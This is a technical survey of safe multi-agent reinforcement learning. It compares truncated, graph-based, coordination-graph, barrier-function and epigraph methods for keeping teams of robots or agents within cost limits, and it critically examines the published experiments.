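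Restricting policies to immediate neighbours restores some decay. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) shows that influence then fades at a rate of γ per hop. Faster decay requires a limit on how strongly the policies react.

Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, include the policies in the measure of influence:

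$$H^\pi = E^{\mathrm{s}} + E^{\mathrm{a}}\,\Pi(\pi).$$

$E^{\mathrm{s}}$ measures how much a change in one agent's state directly affects another agent's next state, and $E^{\mathrm{a}}$ measures the same for a change in its action. $\Pi(\pi)$ measures how strongly each agent's action probabilities respond to other agents' states. In the convoy, $E^{\mathrm{s}}$ is zero and all influence passes through the policies. If braking by the vehicle ahead raises a driver's probability of braking by 0.5, the influence is at most 0.5 on the next vehicle, 0.25 on the second, and 0.125 on the third. If every driver copies the vehicle ahead exactly, the influence does not fade.

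For long-run average reward, where discounting cannot help, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that influence decays if the spectral radius of $H^\pi$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. On a ring road where every vehicle follows another, the spectral radius equals the strength of the drivers' reactions, 0.5 in this example. Under earlier tests, which used the worst possible action, the vehicles would count as fully coupled however weakly the drivers react.

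More random policies react less to another agent's state. For softmax policies, which turn scores into action probabilities, the reaction is at most $L/(2\tau)$, where $L$ measures how much the other agent's state can change the scores and the temperature $\tau$ controls randomness. With $L = 1$, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 5 reduces this bound from 0.5 to 0.1, but it also moves the policy further from the best one.

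In a safety task, avoiding a collision often requires a sharp reaction to the vehicle ahead, and sharp reactions carry influence down the line of vehicles. The neighbourhood that a cost critic needs can therefore grow as the team learns to be safe. Chakraborty and colleagues do not study constraints, but their decay result applies to costs as well as rewards. Their policy improvement guarantee assumes access to exact truncated values, which agents cannot generally compute from local data.

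### Results for different neighbourhood sizes

Ying and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. In a synthetic task with ten agents in a line, ranges of $\kappa = 1$, $2$ and $5$ gave similar results, while $\kappa = 0$ did slightly worse and had more violations during training. In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves up and down to roll a ball to the left. With ten pistons, $\kappa = 2$ and $\kappa = 3$ earned the most reward, and violations were low at every range. With 20 pistons, $\kappa = 3$ reached about the same performance as $\kappa = 1$ in fewer updates.

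In the third task, 25 users send data through 16 shared access points. If two users choose the same point at the same time, both transmissions fail. Here $\kappa = 1$ clearly outperformed $\kappa = 0$, because users have to learn which points their neighbours will use.

The constraints in those tests encouraged or discouraged varied behaviour, which is quite different from limiting accidents. For a comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian, Ying and colleagues used ordinary cumulative costs to limit the height of the pistons and the number of transmissions.

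| Method | Pistonball: reward | Pistonball: violation | Wireless: reward | Wireless: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, local information | 51.8 ± 1.3 | 0.049 | 3.37 ± 0.11 | 0.19 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, global information | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 0.069 | 3.35 ± 0.13 | 0.40 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, local information and neighbourhood reward | 48.2 ± 6.2 | 0.218 | 3.11 ± 0.67 | 1.19 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, local information and own reward | 41.1 ± 18.8 | 0.093 | 3.15 ± 0.61 | 1.58 |

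Removing global information from MAPPO-Lagrangian roughly tripled the violations in both tasks, even when each agent's reward included its neighbours' rewards. The comparison is close to a controlled test of the global state, although the reward also changed.

Ying and colleagues' method also used only local information, and it had the lowest violations. Its reward was too close to that of the global version of MAPPO-Lagrangian to tell them apart. Local information alone therefore does not explain why the local variants failed. Ying and colleagues' agents probably did better than those variants because they share their multipliers and cost predictions, so each one learns how it affects its neighbours' limits.

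### Truncating MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies truncation to the trust-region approach behind MACPO. The method replaces each agent's advantage with a truncated advantage calculated from the agent's κ-hop neighbourhood. Because the advantage is a difference between two values, if truncation changes each value by at most $e$, it changes the advantage by at most $2e$. This error is bounded under two assumptions about correlation decay.

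The method combines the truncation error with the trust-region bound to give each agent a local objective. In outline, the safety condition is

$$\text{current cost} + \text{predicted change} + \text{allowance for policy change} + \text{allowance for truncation} \;\le\; d.$$

Suppose the current cost is 0.8 and the limit is 1. If the two allowances total 0.15, an update may raise the predicted cost by up to 0.05. If they total 0.25, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 0.05, even though the team is already within its limit. A small neighbourhood therefore makes the method more conservative as well as less accurate.

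Zhang and colleagues prove that the joint policy can improve while meeting the safety constraints if the agents update their κ-hop policies one after another. The practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, only penalises violations, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, so the theorem does not guarantee that every policy it produces during training is safe.

The experiments used three Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks: Ant, ManyAgent Ant and a coupled HalfCheetah. According to the conference slides for *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, performance improved considerably once κ reached 3, and in some tasks it approached or exceeded that of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

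### Do a robot's joints test scalability?

The Ant result is weak evidence for truncation, because a range of three hops covers the whole robot. The task divides the robot among four agents, and no two agents in a connected network of four are more than three hops apart. The same is true if κ counts links between joints. From one ankle, it takes one link to reach the hip, a second to cross the body to another hip, and a third to reach that leg's ankle. At $\kappa = 3$, then, the critic can receive information about every joint, so it unsurprisingly performs about as well as one that takes the global state. Only the results for smaller κ test truncation, and performance was worse there.

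The theory also fits a robot's body poorly, because there is little reason to expect influence between its parts to fade with distance. The parts are rigidly connected, so a push from one leg almost immediately moves every other leg and the torso, whose position determines the safety cost.

These tasks also have few agents. The original experiments used two to six, and the global state of a single robot is small enough for an ordinary neural network. A more demanding test would keep κ fixed while the team grows from ten agents to hundreds, and compare constraint violations with those under a global critic for as long as training one remains practical. Ying and colleagues' tests with 20 pistons and 25 wireless users come closer but are still small.

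### Where truncation fails

Truncation saves little when agents interact densely. In the wireless task, users are neighbours if they share an access point, so diagonally adjacent users count. The user in the centre of the 5-by-5 grid has 9 users in its one-hop neighbourhood, counting itself, and all 25 in its two-hop neighbourhood. If every agent interacts directly with every other, one hop covers the whole team. The theory also assumes a fixed network, but robots change neighbours as they move. Graph-based critics can update the links to match.

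A short-range critic can also miss costs when effects spread quickly. Even in a network with few links, a disturbance can cross many of them before it fades, as in a convoy where every driver brakes hard. The critic then detects the danger only when it is close, and the critic for a vehicle at the front does not account for the crash that vehicle causes at the back.

A limit that binds the whole team can make distance irrelevant. Suppose ten machines share a fuse that blows if more than seven run at once, and each runs half the time. A critic that receives the states of only three machines, all running, predicts a 23% chance of a blown fuse. Given all ten states, the probability is either 0 or 1, and the furthest machine matters as much as the nearest. The critic's prediction may be correct on average for now, but it becomes outdated as soon as the other machines run more or less often. Adding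 the total number of running machines to the critic's input would solve the problem without the rest of the global state.

Truncation can still work with a shared limit if the total cost is a sum of local costs. Each critic then predicts the costs in its own neighbourhood, and the agents need to agree only on the multiplier. Agents that do not affect each other's states can reach that agreement with the consensus method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues. Ying and colleagues' critics can handle neighbours that affect each other's states, but in their setting each agent has its own limit.

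## Can graph-based critics keep larger teams safe?

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so a critic trained with five agents cannot run with six. Graph-based methods apply one small function to every neighbour or every pair of agents, so the size of the team can change. Policies trained this way with eight agents have controlled up to 512 in simulation, and at least about 98% of the agents stayed safe throughout. But in those tests, crowding stayed constant as the team grew, and each agent had its own safety limit rather than a budget shared by the whole team.

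### One function for every neighbour

A graph network treats each agent, obstacle and goal as a node and links every agent to whatever it can sense or hear. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, use a typical design in their method, SS-MARL. For each link, a small network turns the features of the two nodes and their relative position and velocity into a message $m_{ij}$. Agent $i$ then combines its messages:

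$$v_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g(m_{ij}), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

The network learns attention weights $w_{ij}$, which are larger for more important neighbours. Each agent's resulting vector has the same length whether the agent has two neighbours or twenty. After $k$ rounds, the vector can contain information from $k$ links away, so the number of rounds plays the role of κ in a truncated critic. A centralised critic can pool all the agents' vectors and predict a single number from them.

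This design assumes that agents of the same type are interchangeable and that they affect each other mainly through the links. It can also lose the number of neighbours, because three identical neighbours give the same weighted average as one. For the fuse that blows when more than seven machines run at once, an average of 80% running could mean eight machines out of ten, which would blow the fuse, or four out of five, which would not.

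Another approach writes the team's value as a sum over pairs:

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i<j} q(s_i, s_j, a_i, a_j).$$

A graph-based critic that links every pair of agents applies the same function $q$ to each pair and adds the results, so ten agents give 45 terms. This form suits a count of collisions, because each collision involves two agents. It does not suit a fuse that blows when the eighth machine starts, because if the machines are identical, the sum can only be a quadratic function of the number running, and a quadratic cannot stay at 0 through seven machines and then jump to 1 at the eighth.

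### Choosing actions in pairs

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) presents CG-CMARL, a method that uses values for pairs of agents. A coordination graph records which agents' choices jointly affect a reward or cost, and the graph in CG-CMARL links every pair. One network takes the positions and velocities of two agents and the positions of all the landmarks the agents have to reach. Each agent has 25 possible actions, so the network predicts a reward value and a cost value for each of the pair's 625 action combinations.

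The agents then act on the combined value $q_R - \lambda q_C$. As with separate reward and cost critics, the training targets do not include the multiplier $\lambda$, so an operator can adjust it to change the balance between reward and safety without retraining the network.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the cost value assumes the pair will choose whatever earns the most reward after the current action. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call this conservative because the real team will be more careful, but it can also lead to more cost. Suppose a robot can take a main road to a busy junction, or an alley so narrow that it hits another robot on 30% of trips, however carefully it drives. At the junction, a robot that ignores safety always crashes, while a careful one always stops in time. The predicted cost is 1 for the main road and 0.3 for the alley, so with a high multiplier the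 robot takes the alley and has more collisions than it would have on the main road.

The paper also describes, but does not test, a version that takes $\lambda$ as an input and learns the right values for each setting, which would remove this problem.

To choose their actions, the agents use an algorithm called Max-Sum. For each action an agent could take, each of its pairs reports the best value the pair could reach if the partner responded well. The agent adds up these reports and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose robot B forms one pair with A and another with C:

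| B's action | Best value with A | Best value with C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 4 |

B waits, although A and B would do better as a pair if B went. In a chain like this one, Max-Sum finds the best joint choice. When every agent is linked to every other, the messages travel in loops and may never settle. CG-CMARL therefore blends each new message with the previous one and stops after ten rounds. For ten agents, this takes about 280,000 operations per time step, whereas a full search would compare about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions.

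The agents must exchange these messages at every step, both during and after training. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe this as decentralised execution because no pair needs the global state. But each agent is paired with every other agent, so an agent that evaluates all its pairs needs every agent's position and velocity.

Training also used information from the whole team. A pair's reward was the sum of its two agents' difference rewards, which measure how much closer each agent brings the team to covering all the landmarks. Calculating them requires every agent's position, but the pair's network receives only two. If a third agent reaches a landmark first, the pair's reward changes because of a position that the network does not receive.

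### Four sources of error

The paper bounds the distance between the learned values $\hat{Q}$ and the best joint values $Q^*$:

$$\|\hat{Q} - Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{MS}}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \epsilon_{\mathrm{NN}}.$$

The structural error $\beta$ comes from splitting the team's value into pairs. In the example above, the learned future value is 3 for B's pair with A, which requires B to go, and 2 for B's pair with C, which requires B to wait. These values sum to 5, but the three robots can achieve at most 4. Max-Sum corrects B's choice at the current step, but the learned values still overestimate later steps.

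The second term covers Max-Sum's failure to find the best joint action when messages travel in loops. The third comes from having only $n$ samples, and the fourth from the limits of the neural network.

The paper's discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the first two errors by 100. The resulting loss of reward can be up to 200 times that, so the bound allows a loss of 20 for a structural error of 0.001 per step. The bound is more useful for identifying where errors come from than for predicting their size, and it doesn't limit the number of collisions.

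The theory assumes that agents do not affect each other's movement, that rewards and costs are sums over pairs, and that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. From these, the paper concludes that there is no duality gap and that training finds the best multiplier. The one-step game with choices A and B meets all three assumptions but has a duality gap, so this conclusion does not hold in general. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy that the agents execute.

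### Results with 3 to 10 agents

In the test task, Simple Spread, a team of agents has to cover an equal number of landmarks without overlapping. According to the paper, agents that collide pass through each other, so the assumption about movement holds. The table shows averages over two training seeds. DCG is an earlier coordination-graph method that has no separate cost value.

| Agents | Method | Landmarks covered | Overlapping pairs per step |
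|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda = 0$ | 47.6% | 0.0055 |
| 3 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 46.2% | 0.0037 |
| 3 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda = 1$ | 17.5% | 0.0034 |
| 3 | DCG, best coverage | 24.2% | 0.0322 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, safer setting | 10.0% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 27.6% | 0.107 |
| 10 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.8% | 0.053 |
| 10 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda = 2$ | 12.2% | 0.034 |
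| 10 | MAPPO, safer setting | 17.4% | 0.039 |
| 10 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 0.025 |

With three agents, CG-CMARL was clearly better than the other methods. Most of its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian has little to do with the cost values, because CG-CMARL was already ahead on both measures with $\lambda = 0$. (The paper's text gives 70–82% coverage for three agents, but its own results peak at 47.6%.)

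With ten agents, the averages do not support the paper's claim that CG-CMARL outperforms every baseline. MAPPO-Lagrangian covered slightly more landmarks than CG-CMARL with $\lambda = 2$ and had fewer overlaps. But MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across the two seeds, so the order could easily change.

The agents also shrank as the team grew. Their radius was 0.08 in teams of three and four, 0.065 in teams of six and 0.051 in teams of ten. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that at $\lambda = 1$, the chance that a given pair overlaps stayed between about 0.1% and 0.2% for every team size. But two agents at random positions are about 60% less likely to overlap with a radius of 0.051 than with a radius of 0.08. The measured chance fell by only 31% from four agents to ten, which suggests that the larger team avoided collisions less well. The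 team's total overlaps, which a shared budget would limit, rose about fivefold.

These experiments did not test whether training finds a multiplier that meets a given budget. The budget was zero, so the learned multiplier could only rise until it reached its cap, and the reported results use multipliers set by hand. All pairs within a team shared one network, but each team size needed its own because the network's input includes all the landmarks.

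### Barrier functions and DGPPO

Robots often need to avoid collisions altogether, and for this a barrier function can replace the cost budget. A barrier function $B$ assigns each state a number that is zero or negative in a set of safe states. From any state in that set, some action must satisfy

$$B(s') \le (1 - a)\,B(s), \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. (The general definition allows other functions in place of $a B(s)$.) With $a = 0.3$, a robot can use up at most 30% of its safety margin in one step. If it has a margin of 1 metre, it must keep at least 0.7 metres after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.34 after three. It can move closer to the danger but never reaches it.

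The distance to the nearest obstacle is usually not a valid barrier function. A fast robot one metre from a wall may have no action that keeps enough distance, because it cannot brake in time. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, therefore learn the function. Their method, DGPPO, comes from the same research group as Def-MARL, the method without a multiplier described at the start. Like MADAC's, its safety critic predicts the worst moment ahead:

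$$V_i = \max_{t \ge 0} h_i(o_{i,t}),$$

where $h_i$ is positive when agent $i$'s observation $o_{i,t}$ shows a violation. If the agents keep following the same deterministic policy, this value cannot rise over time, because each step leaves fewer moments to take the maximum over. When the value is negative, it therefore satisfies the barrier condition automatically. The critic protects only states from which the current policy stays safe, however, and it has to be relearned as the policy changes.

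DGPPO needs no Lagrange multiplier. The actor learns from the task advantage when a sampled step meets the barrier condition, and otherwise learns only to reduce the violation. The weight on violations starts at 1 and doubles twice, halfway and three quarters of the way through training.

The task critic is centralised during training and averages the features of all the agents. The safety critic is decentralised and receives only an agent's local graph, which contains whatever is within that agent's sensing range. After training, the agents need only the actor, which also works on the local graph.

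Zhang and colleagues tested teams of three agents on seven tasks, including reaching goals among obstacles, pushing a package and rotating a heavy bar. They trained with three seeds and tested each policy from 32 starting positions. The safety rate is the share of agents that avoid every violation for a whole run. DGPPO kept this rate close to 100% with the same settings on every task, and performed the tasks best among the methods that were about as safe. It also performed well with five and seven agents on the task of forming a line.

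The baselines were MAPPO-Lagrangian and InforMARL, a graph-based method that penalises violations within the reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian also used a graph network, so the graph does not explain DGPPO's lead over it. MAPPO-Lagrangian's official code updates the multiplier so slowly that the result depends largely on the starting value. A low starting value led to frequent violations, and a high one led to poor task performance. Updating the multiplier much faster made training unstable.

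Replacing the learned barrier function with the raw distance measure in the package task lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

### Epigraph form and Def-MARL

Def-MARL, from Zhang and colleagues, also aims for no violations but puts the problem in epigraph form. Let $J(\pi)$ be the task cost, which the team wants to minimise, and let $h(\pi)$ be the worst violation, which must not exceed zero. The epigraph form adds a target $z$ for the task cost and looks for the lowest target that the team can meet safely:

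$$\min_z z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\} \le 0.$$

Suppose a robot has three routes. The last three columns show the value of the maximum for different targets.

| Route | Task cost | Worst violation | $z = 6$ | $z = 8$ | $z = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 8 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Detour | 12 | −2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

With a target of 6, no route brings the value down to zero, so the target is too ambitious. With a target of 8, the slow route does, and this is the solution. With a target of 20, the robot takes the detour because that route has the widest safety margin. Raising the target therefore shifts the robot's focus from the task to safety. A large $z$ does not make the updates larger, because $z$ is subtracted from the cost instead of multiplying it as a Lagrange multiplier would.

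During training, Def-MARL gives the actor many different targets $z$ and subtracts the cost just incurred from the target after each step. As in DGPPO, the task critic receives the global state and the safety critic receives local observations. Both critics also receive $z$.

After training, every agent still uses the safety critic at each step to find the lowest target that appears safe from its own observation. In theory, connected agents should then share these targets and all adopt the highest, because the agent in the most danger needs the highest one. Sharing made little difference in six tasks with three agents. The safety rate was between 97.9% and 99.0% without it, and between 96.9% and 99.0% with it.

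The local safety critic works here because the limit is zero violations, which a team meets exactly when each of its agents does. A shared budget above zero would require dividing the budget among the agents or adding up their violations.

In eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and had much lower task costs. Zhang and colleagues also flew three small drones through a narrow corridor to a set of goals, from 16 starting positions. Def-MARL succeeded every time. Decentralised model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a known model of the drones, succeeded in 62.5% of runs. The centralised version had information about every drone but never succeeded, because it got stuck in plans that sent only the nearest drone through.

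### Averages can hide a crash

Both methods assume, often wrongly, that an agent's own observation determines the worst violation ahead. Suppose a wall hides the other road at a junction, and another robot is there half the time. Crossing has a worst value of −1 if the road is empty, which means it is safe, and 0.5 if the robot is there, which means a crash. A critic trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average, −0.25. It therefore classifies crossing as safe, although half of all crossings end in a collision.

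The same averaging causes no harm when the constraint is a budget on expected cost, because the predicted cost of 0.5 is the expected cost. A limit of zero depends on the worst case, which an average understates. A safety critic with the global state could distinguish the two cases during training, but the robots could not use it when acting. Neither paper compares local and global safety critics.

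Def-MARL reduces the problem with a margin. It adjusts $h$ so that safe values are at most −0.5 and violations at least 0.5, then requires a prediction of −0.4 or less. If the only possible values are −0.5 and 0.5, this allows a hidden collision risk of at most 10%. In the line-forming task, removing this requirement lowered the safety rate from 98.6% to 93.4%. Tightening it to −0.5 raised the rate to 100%, but the task cost was about 25% higher than with no margin.

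### Safety outside the critic

Some methods improve how agents coordinate when acting and leave the critics mostly unchanged. Patel and Truong's Co2PO keeps centralised reward and cost critics for training and adds a shared blackboard. Each agent uses its own observation to predict whether it will incur a cost within a set number of steps. If the risk is high enough, it posts a summary of its position, its intended movement and a signal of whether it will yield. The other agents read a fixed number of these posts before they act, so the actor's input does not grow with the team.

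The agents read the posts whose state summaries point in the most similar direction to their own, which may not be the ones that matter most. If the summaries were plain coordinates, a robot at (1, 1) would choose a post from a robot at (10, 10) over one from a robot at (1, −1), although the robot at (1, −1) is much closer.

Co2PO earned more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian in the speed-limit tasks, but its average cost at the end of training was 12.3, compared with 1.5 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 6.9 for MACPO. In navigation tasks with several goals, the paper reports that HAPPO, which has no cost constraint, had the best result within the budget. It also states that no method met the budget in any of those tasks, so the meaning of that comparison is unclear.

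*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* uses a low-level controller, rather than the critic, to enforce safety. A constraint manifold is the set of states in which the safety conditions hold. The learned policy selects what the robot should try to do, and the controller changes the command where necessary to keep the robot within that set. For example, if a robot at its minimum distance from another is commanded to move diagonally towards it, the controller can remove the part of the movement that closes the gap and keep the sideways part. An error in the critic then mainly affects how well the robot does its task. Safety depends on the controller's sensors and on how well it predicts the effect of each command.

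A controller that corrects only the current step can also leave a robot stuck. Zhang and colleagues showed this with GCBF+, an earlier method that uses a barrier function to correct a given policy. The GCBF+ robot stopped behind a large obstacle, while a DGPPO robot went around it.

### Training with a few agents, testing with hundreds

SS-MARL takes a more conventional approach to safety than DGPPO and Def-MARL. Its reward and cost critics pool information from every agent during training, while its actors use local graphs and messages from neighbours. It limits the expected number of collisions per agent and updates the agents much as MACPO does, with the same flawed bound on cost. If an agent exceeds several limits, a recovery step gives more weight to the larger violations. For example, violations of 1 and 3 get weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

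Du and colleagues trained teams of three, six and nine agents to reach separate goals, with a limit of one collision per agent per episode. All the agents reached their goals in 100% of test runs with three agents, 93% with six and only 3% with nine. Running the three-agent policy on larger teams without retraining worked far better than training with more agents. Even with 96 agents, the whole team succeeded in over 90% of runs.

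Part of this difference may come from episode length, since the transfer tests lasted 200 steps instead of 100 and larger teams had further to travel. Du and colleagues report fewer than five collisions per agent with 96 agents. At the rate allowed in training, the limit for 200 steps would be two, so the result does not show that the larger team met it.

| Method | Critics in training | Needed when acting | Constraint | Largest team trained | Largest team tested |
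|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-CMARL | Reward and cost values for each pair, with all landmarks | Max-Sum messages between all pairs | Pairwise collisions | 10 | 10 |
| DGPPO | Centralised task critic, local safety critic | Information from neighbours | No violations by any agent | 8 | 512, after training with 8 |
| Def-MARL | Centralised task critic, local safety critic | Information from neighbours and the safety critic | No violations by any agent | 16 | 512, after training with 8 |
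| SS-MARL | Centralised reward and cost critics | Messages from neighbours | Expected collisions per agent | 9 | 96, after training with 3 |
| Co2PO | Centralised reward and cost critics | Shared blackboard | Average cost across the team | Seven standard tasks | The same tasks |

Training is still hard to scale. Def-MARL could not train with more than 16 agents because its centralised training ran out of GPU memory. Transferring a trained policy to a larger team avoids this limit, because the centralised critic is not needed after training.

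With 512 agents, the safety rate was 98.5% for DGPPO and 99.5% for Def-MARL. In both tests, the area grew with the team, so each agent had about as many neighbours as before. The results show that a policy keeps working when similar local situations occur in many places at once, but they don't cover more crowded areas. Zhang and colleagues state that DGPPO cannot handle a much higher density than it was trained on.

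DGPPO's theory covers larger teams only if the barrier function works for as many agents as can fit within slightly more than twice the sensing range. In the navigation tasks, agents have a radius of 0.05 and a sensing range of 0.5, so more than 300 can fit. Training with eight agents cannot establish that the barrier function works for that many.

A high safety rate per agent can also hide frequent team failures. At 98.5%, about eight of the 512 agents violate a constraint in an average run. If violations were independent, the whole team would stay safe in fewer than one run in 2,000. If they always came in pairs, as collisions between two agents do, the team would stay safe in about one run in 50.

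## Does a global view reduce the training interactions needed?

No published experiment appears to answer this question for teams with a cost budget. The nearest comparisons change something else along with the critic's input, and tests without a budget have given conflicting results. In late 2026, a method called CA-MAMBA sharply reduced the number of interactions by using a learned simulator, but the methods it outperformed also had centralised critics.

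### What a fair test would measure

An interaction is one step that the whole team takes in the environment. A fair test would change only the cost critic's input, from the global state to each agent's own history, and keep the actors, algorithm, number of interactions and amount of tuning the same. Comparing MAPPO-Lagrangian with independent PPO-Lagrangian, where each agent trains alone with its own critics, would be almost as useful. This comparison also changes the reward critic, so it could show that a global view helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the reward critic or the cost critic.

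The main measure would be the number of training interactions a team needs to meet its cost limit while earning a given reward. The reward has to be included because a team can stay within the limit by doing almost nothing. Shmueli and Shperberg trained MAPPO-Lagrangian on a four-legged robot that incurs a cost when it moves too fast. After a million interactions, its cost was close to zero, but only because the robot had barely learned to walk.

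Violations during training need to be measured separately from learning speed. Suppose one team takes 100 episodes to learn to stay within its collision limit and exceeds the limit by three collisions in each, while another takes 200 episodes and exceeds it by one in each. The first team learns twice as fast but causes 300 excess collisions instead of 200.

### The nearest tests

Most papers on safe multi-agent reinforcement learning do not test independent constrained learners. Gu and colleagues ran independent PPO only without a constraint, and Patel and Truong's four baselines all have centralised critics. Diddigi and colleagues did include independent constrained learners, but they reported penalties after training, not the number of interactions needed. When Ying and colleagues removed global information from MAPPO-Lagrangian, violations roughly tripled, but the reward signal also changed.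 Their theoretical bound of about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples covers only their own truncated critics, so it cannot be used to compare local and global critics.

*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) comes close to testing this. It trained both independent PPO and MAPPO on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using traffic data from three real road networks. The paper's own method, with a learned multiplier, improved on MAPPO by 12.60% and on independent PPO by 10.29%, which puts independent PPO slightly ahead of MAPPO. But the independent agents maximised local rewards and the MAPPO agents shared one actor network, so the critic was not the only difference between the two baselines. The fixed penalty also leaves out the changing multiplier, where a global cost critic should help most.

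The missing test would now take little computing time. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates power grids entirely on a graphics processor. In one task, four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads share a reward and have three safety costs, including one for unsafe voltages. Ten million training steps took 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours when the grid was simulated on an ordinary processor. At that speed, ten runs with each kind of critic would take about half an hour. Pan and colleagues trained the agents with independent PPO and did not compare it with a centralised critic. Each agent observes a summary of voltages across the whole grid, so even a local critic would have some global information.

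Results from separate papers cannot replace the test, because implementations of the same method differ. For example, in the version of MAPPO-Lagrangian that Zheng and colleagues used as a baseline, the multipliers reset each time the algorithm starts updating another actor, so they cannot build up over many rounds of violations.

### Independent PPO against MAPPO without a budget

Researchers have compared centralised and decentralised value functions for longer in tasks without a cost limit. In 2020, most new methods for cooperative teams learned a joint value function. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that independent PPO could match or outperform the best of these methods in StarCraft battles, with little tuning. The paper suggested that PPO copes well with teammates whose behaviour keeps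 changing. Soon afterwards, Yu and colleagues combined PPO with a joint critic, a method now known as MAPPO.

Later comparisons of learning speed have mostly favoured MAPPO. On a routing benchmark, *CAMAR* (2025) found that MAPPO learned fastest, scoring above 0.60 after about 3 million steps, while independent PPO started slowly and kept improving. Two other methods with centralised critics, MADDPG and MASAC, did much worse as the tasks changed. The paper suggests the critics may be a cause, since each must evaluate the combined states and actions of all agents, so its input grows with the team.

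*Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews* (2025) reports a similar gap. MAPPO converged after about 4,000 episodes, while independent PPO had not converged after 5,000. Their final results differed less, with MAPPO's average resilience score about 3% higher over 31 test days. Independent PPO took the least computing time per episode.

A critic can be much more accurate without making the team much better. *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026) measured how much of the variation in the training targets each critic predicted on a benchmark in which robots form temporary groups to assemble products. MAPPO's critic predicted most of it and independent PPO's far less, yet both methods learned to deliver products steadily in all three task types. A low score does not necessarily mean the critic is bad. For the robot that has not looked for the box at the junction, a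 constant prediction of 0.2 is the correct average, although it explains none of the variation between trips.

These results don't settle the constrained case, partly because costs are often much rarer than rewards. Suppose a collision happens on 1% of trips. Estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 trips. A critic that receives the other robot's position may need fewer trips, but if the actor cannot observe that position, its updates become noisier. Tests with frequent rewards don't show which effect is larger.

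Tests with a fixed reward also leave out the relearning that local critics must do when the multiplier changes. Success is measured differently in constrained tasks, where going 3% over budget breaks the limit even though earning 3% less reward may be good enough.

### Learning from imagined episodes

CA-MAMBA, which Shmueli and Shperberg introduced in October 2026, saves interactions by training the actors mostly on episodes that never happened. It extends MAMBA, an earlier multi-agent method without costs, by learning a simulator that predicts costs as well as rewards. Training repeats four steps:

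1. The team plays a real episode, which goes into a store of past experience.
2. The simulator learns from that store. For each agent it keeps a summary of the agent's history and predicts the next summary, the team's reward and the agent's own cost.
3. Starting from stored situations, the simulator generates imagined sequences with 14 steps of reward and cost. The critics learn from these sequences, and the actors then follow the combined advantage $A_R - \lambda A_C$.
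4. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ rises or falls according to the cost of the latest real episode.

CA-MAMBA's critic network attends to the summaries of all the agents, so it is centralised but not state-based, and no other part of CA-MAMBA takes the true global state as input. Before each action, the agents exchange messages about their previous actions and their summaries, so the actors have more than local information.

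The StarCraft tests covered 12 battle maps with two cost limits each, giving 24 configurations, nearly all with three runs per method. Each lost unit adds 1 to the cost, and each surviving unit usually does too if enemies remain at the end, so a team that cannot yet win incurs the full cost. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of the 24 configurations and won more often in 22. The table shows one map, where eight soldiers fight eight others and the cost limit is zero.

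| Method | Interactions | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 100,000 | 2.05 | 95% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 8.00 | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 5.67 | 61% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 5 million | 0.90 | 100% |
| MACPO | 5 million | 8.00 | 0% |

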